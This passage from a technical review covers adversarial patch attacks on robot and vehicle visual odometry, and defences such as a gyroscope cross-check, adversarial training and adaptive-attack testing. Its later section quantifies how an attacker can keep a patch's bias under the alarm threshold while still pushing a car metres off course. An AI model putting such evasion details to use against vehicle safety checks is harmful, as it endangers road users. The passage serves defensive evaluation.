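This works because the simulated detector makes independent mistakes. A real detector that misses a patch in one frame will probably miss it in the next, since the patch looks much the same. A missed attack also does more harm to odometry than to place recognition, because a false rotation stays in the heading, while a wrong place match need not affect the next one. Slowing the robot down may not work for odometry either, because it keeps a poster in view for longer.

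Malone and colleagues describe a defence against false loop closures from earlier work by Ikram and colleagues. It gives friendly robots sample images of attacked scenes so that they can reject loop closures that match those images. This requires someone to have already found the patch.

### Comparing the camera with a gyroscope

A patch can't affect a gyroscope, so a disagreement between the two sensors is evidence of an error. Suppose the yaw per frame has a noise of 0.10 degrees from the camera and 0.05 degrees from the gyroscope, as in the earlier example of weighted fusion. Their difference $d$ then has a standard deviation of

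$$\sigma_d = \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.112^\circ$$

A single-frame alarm at three standard deviations triggers at 0.34 degrees. A bias of 0.05 degrees is far below that. It raises the expected number of alarms in 200 frames only from 0.5 to 1.1, which is too small a difference to notice. The average difference over the same 200 frames is much more informative:

$$z = \frac{|\bar d|}{\sigma_d/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{0.05}{0.112/\sqrt{200}} \approx 6.3$$

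The average lies 6.3 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. Detection takes time, however, because with this bias $z$ reaches 3 only after about 45 frames. If the frames are 1 metre apart and the car steers by the camera alone, it will already be 0.9 metres off its path, enough to leave the pavement on a local road. If it steers by the fused estimate, in which the camera has a weight of 0.2, it will be 0.2 metres off.

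The check doesn't affect clean accuracy unless it raises a false alarm. At 30 frames per second, if the software tests each block of 200 frames separately with a limit of three standard errors, it raises a false alarm about every 40 minutes. A limit of five standard errors practically eliminates false alarms but extends the delay to about 125 frames.

The gyroscope's own bias limits the test. The average difference tends towards $b_v - b_g$, the camera's bias minus the gyroscope's, and no amount of averaging separates the two. If the remaining uncertainty about the gyroscope's bias is $\sigma_b$, the test becomes

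$$z = \frac{|\bar d|}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2/N + \sigma_b^2}}$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.02$ degrees per frame, the bias in the example never exceeds 2.5 standard errors, however long the recording. If the software estimates the gyroscope's bias from the camera, the estimate can also absorb the effect of the attack and bring the difference back to zero. It is safer to measure the gyroscope's bias while the vehicle stands still, when the gyroscope should read almost zero, and to limit how fast the estimate may change afterwards. Timing also helps, because a difference that appears when a poster comes into view and disappears when it leaves is unlikely to come from the gyroscope.

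The calculation also assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. If each visual error lasts ten frames and dominates the difference, $z$ falls from 6.3 to about 2. A tester should therefore measure the spread of 200-frame averages on clean drives instead of deriving it from single frames.

An alarm shows that the sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the vehicle responds by ignoring the camera, a crude patch is enough to disable its visual odometry. The gyroscope also can't detect a false translation. Detecting one requires another sensor, such as a wheel sensor that measures distance travelled or a second camera facing a different way.

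### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network itself by including attacked images in its training data. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have trained an odometry or pose network this way to resist attacks. Literature searches can be misleading because the term has another meaning. *Robot Localization and Mapping Final Report* (2023), a project on learned odometry, uses "adversarial training" to mean that a second network judges how realistic the rebuilt frames look, with no attacker involved.

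The closest related work concerns a depth network. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) inserted a flat picture of an object, such as the back of a car, into two neighbouring street frames at varying distances and angles. They then searched for a change to the picture that would make the object seem farther away. They limited how many pixels could change but not how much each one could change, as with a real sticker.

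During training, the depth network received the altered frame. Its depth map was used to rebuild that frame from the unaltered neighbouring frame, and training reduced the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original without the attack. This requires no measured depth. With a tenth of the object's area altered, the average depth error fell from 6.08 to 0.25 metres, compared with 1.18 metres for a version trained with depth labels. The earlier conference paper, *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), reports almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

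A pose network was part of this training, but it received only the original street frames, so it learned nothing about attacks. To harden it, one would insert the same pattern into both frames and train for the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_P\ \ell\big(f_\theta(I_t^P, I_{t+1}^P),\,T\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the pose network, $I_t^P$ a frame with pattern $P$, and $T$ the true relative pose. The inner search makes training expensive, since ten PGD steps per update mean about eleven times as many passes through the network.

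Cheng and colleagues warn that training without true depth could lead to estimates that are robust but wrong. Odometry has a similar risk, because a pose network that always reports steady forward motion is immune to every patch. Some pose networks already do something similar when given shuffled frames. Tests therefore also have to measure accuracy on unattacked footage of bends, stops and changes of speed.

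### Attacking the protected system

A patch optimised before the protection existed had no reason to avoid it. A fair test includes the protection in the search:

$$\max_P\ \ell_{VO}(P) - \lambda\,A(P)$$

where $\ell_{VO}$ is the position error, $A$ the score that triggers the alarm, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. If the protection changes the image or the weights, $\ell_{VO}$ has to come from the protected system.

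Of the protections described here that filter inputs or raise alarms, only LGS and ILP have been tested this way. Scheurer and colleagues tested both for optical flow, and they note that Chiang and colleagues had already defeated LGS in image classification. Wang, Aouf and colleagues attacked the pose estimator but not the detector. The random alarms of Malone and colleagues don't depend on the image, so there was nothing to attack. Chen and colleagues concede that an attacker could bypass their defence with patches that look more like ordinary texture. They say the defence could keep learning from new attacks, but they tested neither claim.

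Their detector should be easy to include in a search, because gradients can pass through both the texture formula and the autoencoder. However, the attacker would face a conflict, since the dense repeated texture that causes the false matches also raises the alarm. The best measure of how well the defence works would be the position error that remains when the patch has to stay below the alarm threshold.

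By a rough calculation, the gyroscope check, with a limit of three standard errors over 200 frames, almost always detects a bias of 0.05 degrees. An attacker who reduces the bias to 0.024 degrees escapes detection about half the time. Over 200 metres, this weaker bias moves the camera's estimate sideways by 8.3 metres and the fused estimate by 1.7 metres, compared with 17.5 and 3.5 metres for the full bias without the check. The check therefore roughly halves the sideways error, but a test with the old patch alone would suggest that it stops the attack. Setting the bias this precisely would be hard with a printed poster and easier with access to the image stream.

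An adaptive attack can also fail because the search is poor. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe defensive distillation, a training method that cut the success rate of an attack on a classifier from 95 to below 0.5 per cent. It also shrank the gradients the attack uses by a factor of $10^{30}$. With gradients that small, a search can stall even if harmful inputs still exist. The tester should therefore repeat the attack with a smooth substitute for the protection, and with a search that uses no gradients.

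Gkeka and colleagues call for stronger SLAM back ends or separate detectors. A tester can compare these protections by switching on each one alone and then both together. The tester should run every version with no attack, with a random texture, with the old patch and with a new patch optimised against that version. The tester should also count alarms in ordinary bad weather. The framework of Hefny and colleagues is useful here because it expresses fog as visibility in metres. If the alarm sounds at 100 metres of visibility but the estimator works down to 30, the protection stops the vehicle in conditions it could have handled.
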